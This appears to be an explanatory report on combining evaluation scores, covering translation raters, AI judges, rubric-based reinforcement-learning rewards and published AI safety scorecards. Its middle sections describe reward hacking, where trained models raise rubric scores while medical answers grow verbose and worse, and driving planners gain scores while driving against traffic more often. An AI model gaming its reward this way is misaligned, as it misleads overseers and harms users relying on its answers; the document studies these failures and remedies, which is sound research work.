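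The experiment also compared the raters' overall scores with those from a formula that applied the MQM weights to the same raters' marks. The overall scores agreed better with the yardstick on individual segments, with correlations of 0.227 versus 0.170 in one round and 0.250 versus 0.236 in another. In hiring, by contrast, formulas usually do better than people. One reason for the difference may be that this formula is crude. It counts a mistake twice if it affects two words, and it doubles the penalty when a text is twice as long, even if the density of errors is the same. A person can allow for both. The second gap is small, however, and all four correlations are low.

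An overall score can reflect a failure that the rater never marked. Kocmi and colleagues tested raters' attention by replacing part of some translations with random words. Raters using Error Span Annotation marked the damage only 56% of the time, but they scored the damaged version below the original 86% of the time. MQM raters marked it 76% of the time, and their scores fell 78% of the time. Some of the 86% is probably luck, because a rater who noticed nothing would still score the damaged version lower about half the time.

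Error counts also depend heavily on who counts them. WMT's raters marked an average of 3.37 errors per segment, while the raters in the fresh round of MQM marked 0.53 in the same translations. When the fresh-round raters repeated their work two months later, they marked an overlapping error 29% of the time. A pass mark such as "at most one error per segment" would thus fail these translations with one team and pass them with the other, even though the two teams ranked the systems in nearly the same order.

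### Comparing two translations side by side

Raters may be more consistent when they can see two translations at once. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same professional translators use three formats: standard MQM, MQM with two translations side by side, and choosing the better translation without marking errors. They tested five pairs of similar-quality systems in each of two language pairs.

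| Measure | Standard MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Plain choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between raters, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked alike, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared errors marked alike, English–German | 45% | 79% | – |

Agreement was low in every format, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Consistency improved more. With standard MQM, raters often marked an error in one translation and overlooked the same error in the other, which unfairly penalises one system. Part of the improvement could have another cause, since the raters did standard MQM in 2023 and the side-by-side work in 2024.

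All three formats gave the same winner in nine of the ten pairs of systems, and in the tenth the plain choice showed no statistically significant difference. Song and colleagues estimate that a plain choice costs about a third less than MQM. A plain choice is therefore a good way to find out which of two systems is better overall. But it doesn't show what is wrong with either, and two translations that both get the dose wrong may be rated a tie.

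### AI judges scoring essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested whether AI judges can score different criteria independently. Twelve language models from four providers scored 977 Brazilian student essays on five competencies, three times each, and also scored 1,400 American essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The models, which include Claude versions up to Opus 4.6, are now a few generations old.

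Sunkavalli fitted a statistical model to separate the halo effect from real correlation between the competencies. The model predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. The correlation between the parts of the scores that the model didn't predict, called residual halo, averaged 0.26 across the twelve judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

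In Sunkavalli's planned comparison, trained human raters had a lower average, 0.15, but they had rated different essays, in another language and on other traits. He therefore had AI judges score two sets of the American essays on the same traits as the human raters.

| Essay set | The two human raters | Median AI judge | Range of AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 |
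| Set 8 | 0.53 and 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 |

No AI judge showed a larger halo effect than the more halo-prone human rater on either set, which reverses the result of the planned comparison. Sunkavalli still considers the question unresolved. He added this check only after seeing the first result, and the measure is unstable. The same human raters had residual halos of 0.00 to 0.26 when he fitted the model to them alone, but 0.36 to 0.59 when he included the AI judges. There is therefore no good evidence that AI judges are more prone to the halo effect than trained people, and little evidence that they are less prone to it.

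Scoring each competency in a separate request may reduce halo. When six of the cheaper models did this instead of producing all the scores in one response, their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases in five of the six. The scores became more independent, though this alone doesn't make them more accurate.

Severity was a bigger problem than halo. All twelve judges' scores correlated similarly with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but on a 1,000-point scale, the most lenient judge gave 219 points more on average than the most severe. Asking for one holistic score instead of five separate ones shifted the judges' severity by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations. An evaluator who changes the format during a series of tests could mistake such a shift for a change in the systems.

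Differences in severity matter most when a score has to clear a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays in the sample passed on the human scores but failed under one severe AI judge. Adjusting the judge's average with 100 human-scored essays cut these wrongful fails to 10% but produced 16% wrongful passes. A pass/fail decision that relies on an AI judge therefore needs checking against human ratings near the pass mark, even if the judge is good at ranking.

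### One criterion at a time or the whole rubric?

Sending a separate request for each criterion costs more than asking about all the criteria in one request, because the judge has to reread the output each time. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested three AI judges both ways for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). The judges gave a verdict on every criterion either way, so the study compares two kinds of separate scoring. It used 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion, drawn from nine sets of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

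| Judge | Approximate cost, one criterion at a time | Approximate cost, whole rubric at once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.80 | $1.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.50 | $11.50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.20 | $3.40 |

Reading the whole rubric at once saved about 45% with the first two judges and 18% with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's saving may have been smaller because an intermediary routed and billed the requests differently.

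AI judges were about as accurate when they took one criterion at a time as when they read the whole rubric, at least when measured against a fixed competitor. Rao and Callison-Burch compared each judge on each set with Jev, a much cheaper model that returns probabilities instead of written answers. Out of 27 comparisons, the judges were significantly more accurate than Jev in four when they took one criterion at a time and in three when they read the whole rubric. They were significantly less accurate in four either way. These counts could miss a difference of a few percentage points, and the runs for the two methods were eight days apart.

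Separate requests also did little to reduce the mistakes that different judges share. On graded criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong. The AI judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time when they took one criterion at a time and 96.8% when they read the whole rubric. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Separate requests can't correct a judge's misunderstanding of what "accurate" means in the rubric, though they can stop its verdict on style from influencing its verdict on accuracy.

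These results are compatible with Sunkavalli's, because separate requests may make a profile's scores more independent without making the average verdict more accurate. The extra requests are easiest to justify for the one or two attributes on which a severe failure is possible, where a score inflated by a good impression of everything else could do the most harm.

### Failures that show only in the whole

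An evaluator can also divide the output itself into parts. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Time to REFLECT* with research agents, which search for information and write long reports. They inserted one failure at a chosen point in records of the agents' work and had people confirm it was there. An AI judge passed the test if it scored the original higher than the damaged version.

The judges looked at either the whole reasoning record or report, or individual steps or passages. They gave either one overall score or scores on several criteria, which Wang and colleagues averaged. The table shows how often two of the judges passed.

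| Judge and material | Whole, overall score | Whole, several criteria | Parts, overall score | Parts, several criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 22.9% | 37.1% | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 25.0% | 24.1% | 55.7% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4, reports | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |

Looking at individual parts of an output helped in every case. Scoring several criteria helped a great deal with reports, especially when the judge also looked at individual passages, but it made no difference to reasoning when the judge already looked at individual steps. A tie counted as a failure, so figures below 50% don't mean that the judges did worse than guessing. Averaging several scores produces fewer ties than using a single score, which may explain some of the gain on reports.

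The test also favours looking at parts, because every failure in it was a small edit in one place. Close reading was best for spotting missing evidence, poor expression or an agent that had stopped making progress, but judging the whole was still better at catching shallow reflection and reports that had drifted off topic. Each passage of an off-topic report may be accurate and well written, so the judge can see the failure only by comparing the entire report with the question.

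People have the same difficulty. In *EVALET*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which an AI judge picks out fragments of each output and rates them separately. In their example, a chatbot explaining the immune system to a young child describes T cells "shooting their special microscopic guns", which is good for engagement but bad for age-appropriateness. Ten people reviewed ratings of short horror stories and advertisements, using both this tool and a version that gave each output one score per criterion and an explanation.

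With fragments, participants found 48% more problems in the AI judge's ratings (an average of 3.4 against 2.3). Some had accepted high overall scores without checking, while others had ignored the overall scores because they couldn't verify them. But the fragments did not help participants find more problems in the stories and advertisements (2.7 against 3.6, a difference that could be due to chance). Participants said they tended to lose sight of the "bigger picture", such as structure and coherence, and they often went back to reading whole outputs.

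The tool's score for a whole output is the share of fragments that the judge rated positively, so nine harmless fragments and one dangerous one would give 90%. Kim and colleagues chose equal weights for simplicity and suggest that later versions could weight fragments by importance.

### Many criteria, few impressions

Evaluators who score ten criteria separately may not judge each one independently. In Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues' *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), three evaluators rated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They often confused correctness, relevance, bias, consistency and groundedness (whether evidence supports the answer) with one another. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and structure, so they accepted some wrong but well-written answers as credible.

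Some of the answers were very convincing. When asked about a conference that never took place, Gemini described its outcomes and cited credible sources on topics such a conference might have covered. By the third round, Oliveira and colleagues had replaced the rating scales with yes-or-no questions about specific errors. The study is small, its evaluators came from the research team, and the tasks changed from round to round, so it can't separate fatigue from task difficulty.

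Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar pattern in HelpSteer2, a much larger dataset of human ratings of AI assistants' replies, where correctness and overall helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94. With a correlation that high, one score adds very little to the other, whether or not the raters confused the two.

Overlapping criteria can distort a composite score. Suppose a form gives equal weight to six criteria, one for safety and five that mostly reflect how fluent the answer is. Fluency then has about 83% of the weight and safety 17%, although nobody decided that fluency was five times as important. An evaluator can check for this by calculating the correlations between criteria before setting the weights.

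### Estimating the rule that raters use

When raters give an overall score as well as separate ones, an evaluator can try to work out how the raters combine the separate scores. The usual method is to fit a weighted sum and treat the weights as measures of importance. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove that this method can give badly wrong results if the raters' real rule is more complicated than a weighted sum.

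Suppose raters score systems from 1 to 5 on coding and safety, and their overall score is always the lower of the two. If every system they have seen scores higher on coding than on safety, the overall score equals the safety score. A weighted sum with a weight of 1 on safety and 0 on coding then fits the ratings perfectly, and the evaluator concludes that raters don't care about coding. But for a system that scores 5 on safety and 1 on coding, the weighted sum predicts an overall score of 5, while the raters would give it 1.

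Kitch and Shah assume only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. This allows for thresholds, minimums and interactions between criteria. Among all the rules that meet the condition, their method looks for the one that minimises

prediction error + λ × distance from a weighted sum.

A large λ keeps the rule close to a weighted sum, and a small λ lets it follow the data. The method chooses λ by testing each rule on ratings that it didn't use to fit that rule. In simulations, the method did about as well as a weighted sum when the raters used one, and much better when they used something like a minimum. On hotel reviews from Tripadvisor, it reduced the avoidable part of the error by up to 69%, but the gain was modest compared with the random variation between reviewers.

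Kitch and Shah also applied the method to reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference whose reviewers rate each paper's contribution, soundness and presentation and then give an overall score. Contribution was by far the best predictor of the overall score. They then compared each reviewer's overall score with the score the reviewers' common rule would give for the same three ratings. In a simplified model of how the conference decides, replacing the reviewers' scores with the common rule's would change nearly 16% of decisions.

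Those departures are not always mistakes, because a reviewer may have marked a paper down for a serious flaw, such as plagiarism, that none of the three criteria covers. Kitch and Shah suggest flagging reviews with large departures for someone to examine, which seems wiser than correcting the scores automatically.

For AI systems, even their mild assumption can fail, for example if raters think that hacking skill makes an unsafe system worse. The method also can't reveal a veto if the raters have seen very few systems with a severe failure. To learn how raters treat such systems, an evaluator could add invented profiles, each excellent on everything except one attribute, and ask for an overall score.

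## What happens when a combined score becomes a training target?

A poor rule for combining scores may mislead buyers of a finished AI system, but it changes how a system behaves only when developers use the combined scores in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a judge scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If minor strengths can make up for a severe failure in the combined score, hundreds of rounds of training can teach the model to routinely produce answers with both.

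### What a weighted sum rewards

No program can check whether medical advice is good, so developers often have an AI judge check each answer against a rubric and add up the weights of the criteria it meets. If the model meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, then

expected reward = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Each criterion earns a fixed reward, set by its share of the total weight, however hard it is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care and a reminder to stay hydrated. Both can earn the same reward, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that the model may not have, while the reminder is very easy to add.

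Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria. An answer that gets the urgent decision right and meets nine other criteria scores 0.50. A second answer that gets the decision wrong but meets the same nine criteria and adds two easy reminders scores 0.55, so training favours it.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, measured how cheap such failures are in 60 rubrics written by human experts. Half of the rubrics came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and half from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A criterion counts as core if most of a panel of five experts, all simulated by GPT-5.5, call it essential. Failure score retention is the highest score an answer can keep after failing exactly one core criterion. If all weights are positive,

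failure score retention = 1 − (smallest weight of any core criterion / sum of all weights).

The average was 0.950, the same as for 20 equally weighted criteria. Some of the weights also looked wrong. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where Aich and colleagues could compare the weights with the simulated panel's judgments, criteria with more weight tended to be those the panel considered less essential. Some of these disagreements may be the panel's mistakes. The measure also leaves out gates, which would make a core failure lower the score much more.

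### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows what training on such a sum can do. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medical questions with rubrics that typically had 20 to 30 criteria. They then tested it on HealthBench using two scores. Rubric coverage uses criteria specific to each conversation and is the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness uses physician-written criteria that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

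Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Published work usually reports only coverage, so a reader would have seen only the improvement.

The smaller model's answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in verbose text. Two AI judges that compared pairs of answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs on which they reached a clear verdict.

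The researchers could detect the bad incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing alone. Developers could run this kind of test on any reward before spending money on training.

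### Controls for length, data and the judge

When the researchers halved the length limit, answers became 42% shorter but appropriateness hardly changed, which suggests that long answers weren't the main cause of the problem. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
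| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for departing from the original model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Full ProRubric method | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The training data did not cause the problem, since a copy of the model that learned by imitating the dataset's example answers, without any reward, reached 66.3 for appropriateness. It also roughly matched the best reward-trained models on coverage, so imitation worked better than any of these rewards on the medical measures. But imitation lowered scores on other tests, by 5.7 points on medical exam questions and, for the larger model, by 12 points on graduate-level science questions.

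The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was not the cause either, since a judge from another company, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked eleven of the models in nearly the same order. It gave the untrained model 33.7 for appropriateness and the model trained on the sum 14.4. A strong penalty for departing from the original model prevented most of the damage, but mainly because the model then learned very little.

Changing only the aggregation rule helped while the model was still learning. The researchers grouped the same criteria, word for word, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7 points. A holistic judgement made with the criteria in view was a better training target than a sum of separate verdicts, though more than half of the loss remained.

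### Rewarding complete groups

The full method, ProRubric, has a language model sort each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. In deciding how urgently a patient needs care, these might be ruling out emergencies, investigating the cause and deciding where to send the patient. The language model then rewrites each group as one description. Let qᵢ be 1 if an answer complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise, and let Wₖ be the total weight of group k. The reward is

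gₖ = product of qᵢ over the criteria in group k

reward = (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … + W_K g_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K).

If the model meets each criterion independently, raising pᵢ slightly increases the expected reward at the rate

(Wₖ / total weight) × product of the other probabilities in the same group.

Suppose 12 equally weighted criteria form three groups of four. In one group, the model independently meets each of three easy criteria 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. Under a plain sum, the expected score rises at a rate of 1/12, or 0.083, as the probability of meeting any one criterion increases. If the scores within each group are multiplied and the group results are then averaged, the rate is 0.243 for the hard criterion and 0.027 for each easy one. The model then gains nine times as much from improving on the hard criterion as from the same improvement on an easy one.

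The incentive vanishes if the model rarely meets any of the criteria in a group, because all the rates are then close to zero. Larger groups make this more likely. When the researchers merged each checklist into a single group, about two thirds of the batches of eight answers received identical rewards. The model learns nothing from such batches, because training compares the answers within a batch. Appropriateness stayed at 36.9, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

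Each group's description also ends with a failure clause that cancels the whole group's credit under a stated condition, such as delaying urgent care. With these clauses, recommending a needless high-risk test lowered the score by 5.8 points in the editing experiment. But removing most of them from training lowered appropriateness only from 36.8 to 34.5, a small drop given how much the runs varied. Appropriateness was 36.3 when groups could earn partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem essential. Having the judge score criteria together rather than one at a time matters more.

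Even the full method left appropriateness at 36.8, well below the untrained model's 54.1. The method still adds the group scores together, so a model can raise its score by adding material that completes another group, and the trained model's answers still averaged 9,800 characters. ProRubric did much better with a moderate penalty for departing from the original model, reaching 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. With the same penalty, the weighted sum reached only 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage.

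### Bad aggregation or missing criteria?

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that models could improve on a rubric while their answers got worse. In one medical experiment, AI judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The paper attributes this to rubrics leaving out important ways an answer can fail.

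Both explanations seem partly right. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding one criterion to the weighted sum raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, about as much as grouping the original criteria did. The new criterion was whether the response answered the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. Adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. This test favors the missing-criteria explanation, because the added criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria.

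A model can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures this by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family. A similar gap appeared in the ProRubric experiments. Before training, on 27.5% of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers that DeepSeek failed. After training on the sum, that share rose to about 45%. A better way of combining the scores would not correct those verdicts.

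The damage also depends on the subject. On a separate measure of appropriateness, training on a summed score lowered results by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. Grouping the original criteria recovered little of the loss in science, where most criteria require a real derivation and give no credit for merely naming things. Four subjects are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's style.

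These results come from small models and AI judges, and no clinician rated the trained models' answers. DeepSeek agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the gap was wider for complex answers. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size could differ substantially for larger models.

### A gate on essential criteria

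ProRubric makes all the criteria in a group equally indispensable. A developer can instead mark a few criteria as essential and let the rest add up. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, do this for a model that answers questions about images. They divide criteria into essential and additional ones, score each from 0 to 1, and multiply the weighted sum by a gate. The gate is 0 if

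- the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or
- it scores at least 0.5 but less than 1 on two or more essential criteria.

Across 15 benchmarks, the model trained with the new method averaged 77.7 to 78.2, depending on the training data. Models trained only on whether the final answer was correct averaged 76.4 to 77.4, and the untrained model averaged 73.5. But the new method also changed how the judge checks criteria and rescales scores, so these averages do not show how much the gate contributed.

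The rescaling can also make the gate stricter than it looks. Before applying the gate, the method stretches the scores on each criterion to separate the answers in a batch. If all the answers do well on a criterion but not equally well, the worst gets 0.5 and only the best gets 1. An answer that is nearly perfect on two essential criteria but the best on neither therefore gets a total reward of zero. This may help improve a model's accuracy, but a zero no longer means that the answer failed badly.

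Some criteria matter only if the answer meets another one first. For example, an answer that recommends the wrong drug shouldn't earn credit for getting that drug's dose right. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records such dependencies in a graph and adjusts the credit before adding it up. This targets the problem more precisely than a gate, but it requires identifying the dependencies.

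### Equal weights with unequal effects

Changing the weights is simpler than adding groups or gates. During training, *MetaRubric* (2026) shifts weight towards the kinds of criteria the model still fails, because under fixed weights the criteria it already meets keep their share of the reward. The method starts with four severity classes, ranging from "nice-to-have" to "contraindication", and limits the shifts to preserve the rubric's priorities.

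But a criterion's weight doesn't fully determine its influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus the average for answers that don't. The criterion's real influence on the expected reward is

effective weight = weight × reward gain.

Suppose a judge scores answers with correct citations 20 points higher than other answers, but scores safe answers only 5 points higher than unsafe ones because safety is harder to judge. If the two scores are added with equal weights, correct citations raise the total four times as much as safety does.

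Equalising the gains, which seems the obvious remedy, made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another, even though Fan and colleagues calculated the gains from the true labels. Equalising divides each score by its gain, which magnifies the noise in criteria that the judge can barely distinguish.

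Their own method instead clips extreme scores, so that no criterion can change the reward by more than a fixed amount. Clipping raised the two shares to 77.2% and 16.1%. Training on the clipped scores raised a model's score on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 52.2, while training on the unclipped scores raised it to 45.8.

These rankings treat an answer as better if it meets more criteria, so they don't test how well a reward handles severe failures. Clipping could even reduce the penalty for such failures, because it limits how much one terrible score can lower the total. The importance weights supplied with one of the datasets improved the rankings in only four of ten comparisons, but this result is hard to interpret because the correct ranking counts every criterion equally, which leaves little room for weights to improve it.

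### Trained planners and wrong-way driving

Gates can't protect against a failure that the score leaves out. The first version of the NAVSIM driving score has gates for collisions and leaving the road, but driving against the direction of traffic doesn't lower the score by itself. To test this, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, constructed pairs of trajectories. In each pair, one car followed its route and the other drove at the same speed but was shifted sideways into a lane for oncoming traffic. The researchers kept 42 pairs in which both cars passed the gates, made nearly equal progress, and had identical scores for comfort and time to collision.

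The wrong-way cars travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic. The average scores of the two groups differed by 0.000019 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same trajectories with direction included in the weighted average, the wrong-way cars lost 0.157 with a weight of 2 and 0.278 with a weight of 5. They lost 0.797 when direction was used as a gate instead.

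Training can exploit this omission. The next table compares planners trained to imitate human drivers with versions also trained with reinforcement learning on the NAVSIM score or a similar reward.

| Planner | NAVSIM score before | NAVSIM score after | Direction compliance before | Direction compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive 2B | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.980 | 0.967 |
| ReCogDrive 8B | 0.869 | 0.903 | 0.980 | 0.974 |
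| DiffusionDrive, version 1 to 2 | 0.881 | 0.909 | 0.981 | 0.968 |
| NoRD | 0.738 | 0.846 | 0.946 | 0.963 |

The first three improved their overall scores while complying slightly less with the direction of traffic, but NoRD improved on both. It started with a much lower score, so it had more ordinary mistakes to correct. It also chooses from a fixed set of trajectories based on human driving, which may have helped. A behaviour left out of the score can therefore get worse, but it won't necessarily do so.

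The second version of NAVSIM makes direction a gate and adds measures of lane keeping and comfort. On its official two-stage test, neither ReCogDrive model showed a clear gain after training on the old score, while NoRD's score rose from 0.178 to 0.257. These results do not show what training on the new score would do. TOAD, a method that searches for high-scoring trajectories without retraining the planner, provides a little evidence. Direction compliance fell slightly when TOAD searched for a high score under the first version and rose slightly under the second.

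NAVSIM's comfort test is pass/fail, and planners failed it in just 0.14% of cases, so driving more smoothly could barely raise their scores. After training, the smaller ReCogDrive model's planned paths wobbled more than three times as much as before. Much of this wobble didn't show up in the simulator's scores, which are based on the car's actual motion, because the controller that follows the plan smooths out abrupt movements.

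Training can make even a failure that the score gates more common under different conditions. Zhu and colleagues tested another planner, Qwen-Drive, in 288 difficult scenes where it had to replan every half second. With the controller, the car left the road in 66 scenes before training and 27 after. Without the controller, when the simulator moved the car exactly as planned, the number rose from 26 to 111. Developers who train on a gated score should therefore count the gated failures separately, under conditions that differ from those in training.

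## How do published AI scorecards report uneven systems?

Developers can count a severe failure separately while they train a model, but buyers and regulators mostly depend on published information. Scorecards differ in what they score, how they combine scores, and how much one severe failure changes the total.

### Grades for companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies rather than their models. Seven experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as benchmark results and whistleblowing policies, grouped into six domains. Each expert gave letter grades for whole domains, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, down to 0 for an F), averaged the experts' grades for each domain,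 and then averaged the six domains.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
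| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | F (0.33) |

The letters round down, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B− starts at 2.7.

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers concluded that no leading company had a credible plan, but this had little effect on the overall scores. If Anthropic had scored zero here, its overall score would have fallen by less than 0.3, and it would still have ranked first with a C+. If the institute had used each company's lowest grade as its overall grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would have tied on D+, Google DeepMind would have had a D, and the other six would have failed.

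### Did military use get a failing grade?

Military use is one of nine indicators in the current harms domain and got no grade of its own. Anthropic got the highest grade of any company in that domain, a B−, but the reviewers criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its Claude models and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many children. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied involvement, and its chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system.

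Reviewers also gave Anthropic credit for refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) interviewed Sabina Nong, who led the work of collecting evidence for the index. She pointed out that these limits apply to kinds of use rather than outcomes, so even a strike that hit the wrong target because Claude made an error would not breach them.

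Nobody outside the panel can tell how much the military criticism lowered Anthropic's grade, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. If every indicator in the domain had equal weight, military use would account for 1/54 of the overall score, and dropping from an A to an F on it would lower a company's overall score by only 0.07 points.

Reviewers can also treat a failure almost as a veto. The current harms domain includes four sets of safety benchmarks. On their published averages, xAI's Grok 4.3 equalled Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on three and beat it on the fourth. Yet xAI got an F in the domain and Google DeepMind got a C. The reviewers cited reports that Grok had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale, which a plain average of the benchmarks would have missed. Holistic grading within the domain let them take this into account, but outsiders can't check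 whether they would have treated another company the same way.

One of those benchmark averages also seems to leave out a zero. Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark combines five tests, and Gemini scored 0.00 on the social bias test. Gemini's published average of 0.87 matches the average of the other four tests, but including the zero would lower it to 0.70. The zero may well be a technical fault, because a model that guessed at multiple-choice questions would get some right. Even so, a scorecard should state when it drops a result, since readers would otherwise assume that the average covers all five tests.

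### Mistral's objection

Mistral, the French developer that came last, told the news agency AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times but that the company never answered the survey.

The objection has some merit. One indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards, which is very hard once they have the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). But open models do better on another indicator, because a hospital or law firm can run them without sending private data to the developer. Openness also doesn't explain why Mistral had the worst average on all four sets of benchmarks and no published safety framework of its own. Z.ai, which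 also releases the weights of its leading model, came fifth.

The index is therefore most useful for judging how a company manages risk. It doesn't help a buyer choose between two models from the same company, since both have the same grade.

### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index for models on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines five evaluations:

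- FORTRESS-AA
- CyberSecEval-AA
- Iris Safety-AA
- OR-Bench-AA
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, its own test of whether refusals hold up against common tricks

The first four are versions of public tests. The index combines the share of harmful requests that the model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests that it answers, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. The refusal rate for harmful requests has the larger weight.

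A weighted mean of this kind can still hide a severe failure. Suppose refusing harmful requests has a weight of 70%, answering harmless ones has a weight of 30%, and a fifth of the harmful requests are about biological weapons. (These figures are invented, and the example assumes an ordinary weighted average.) One model helps with every request about biological weapons, refuses all other harmful requests, and answers every harmless one. It scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86. A second model refuses every harmful request but also half of the harmless ones. It scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so it ranks below the model that helps with biological weapons.

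A buyer can avoid this by checking the refusal rate for each kind of harm. Scale Labs, which created the original FORTRESS test, also reports a model's risk and its tendency to refuse harmless requests as separate scores.

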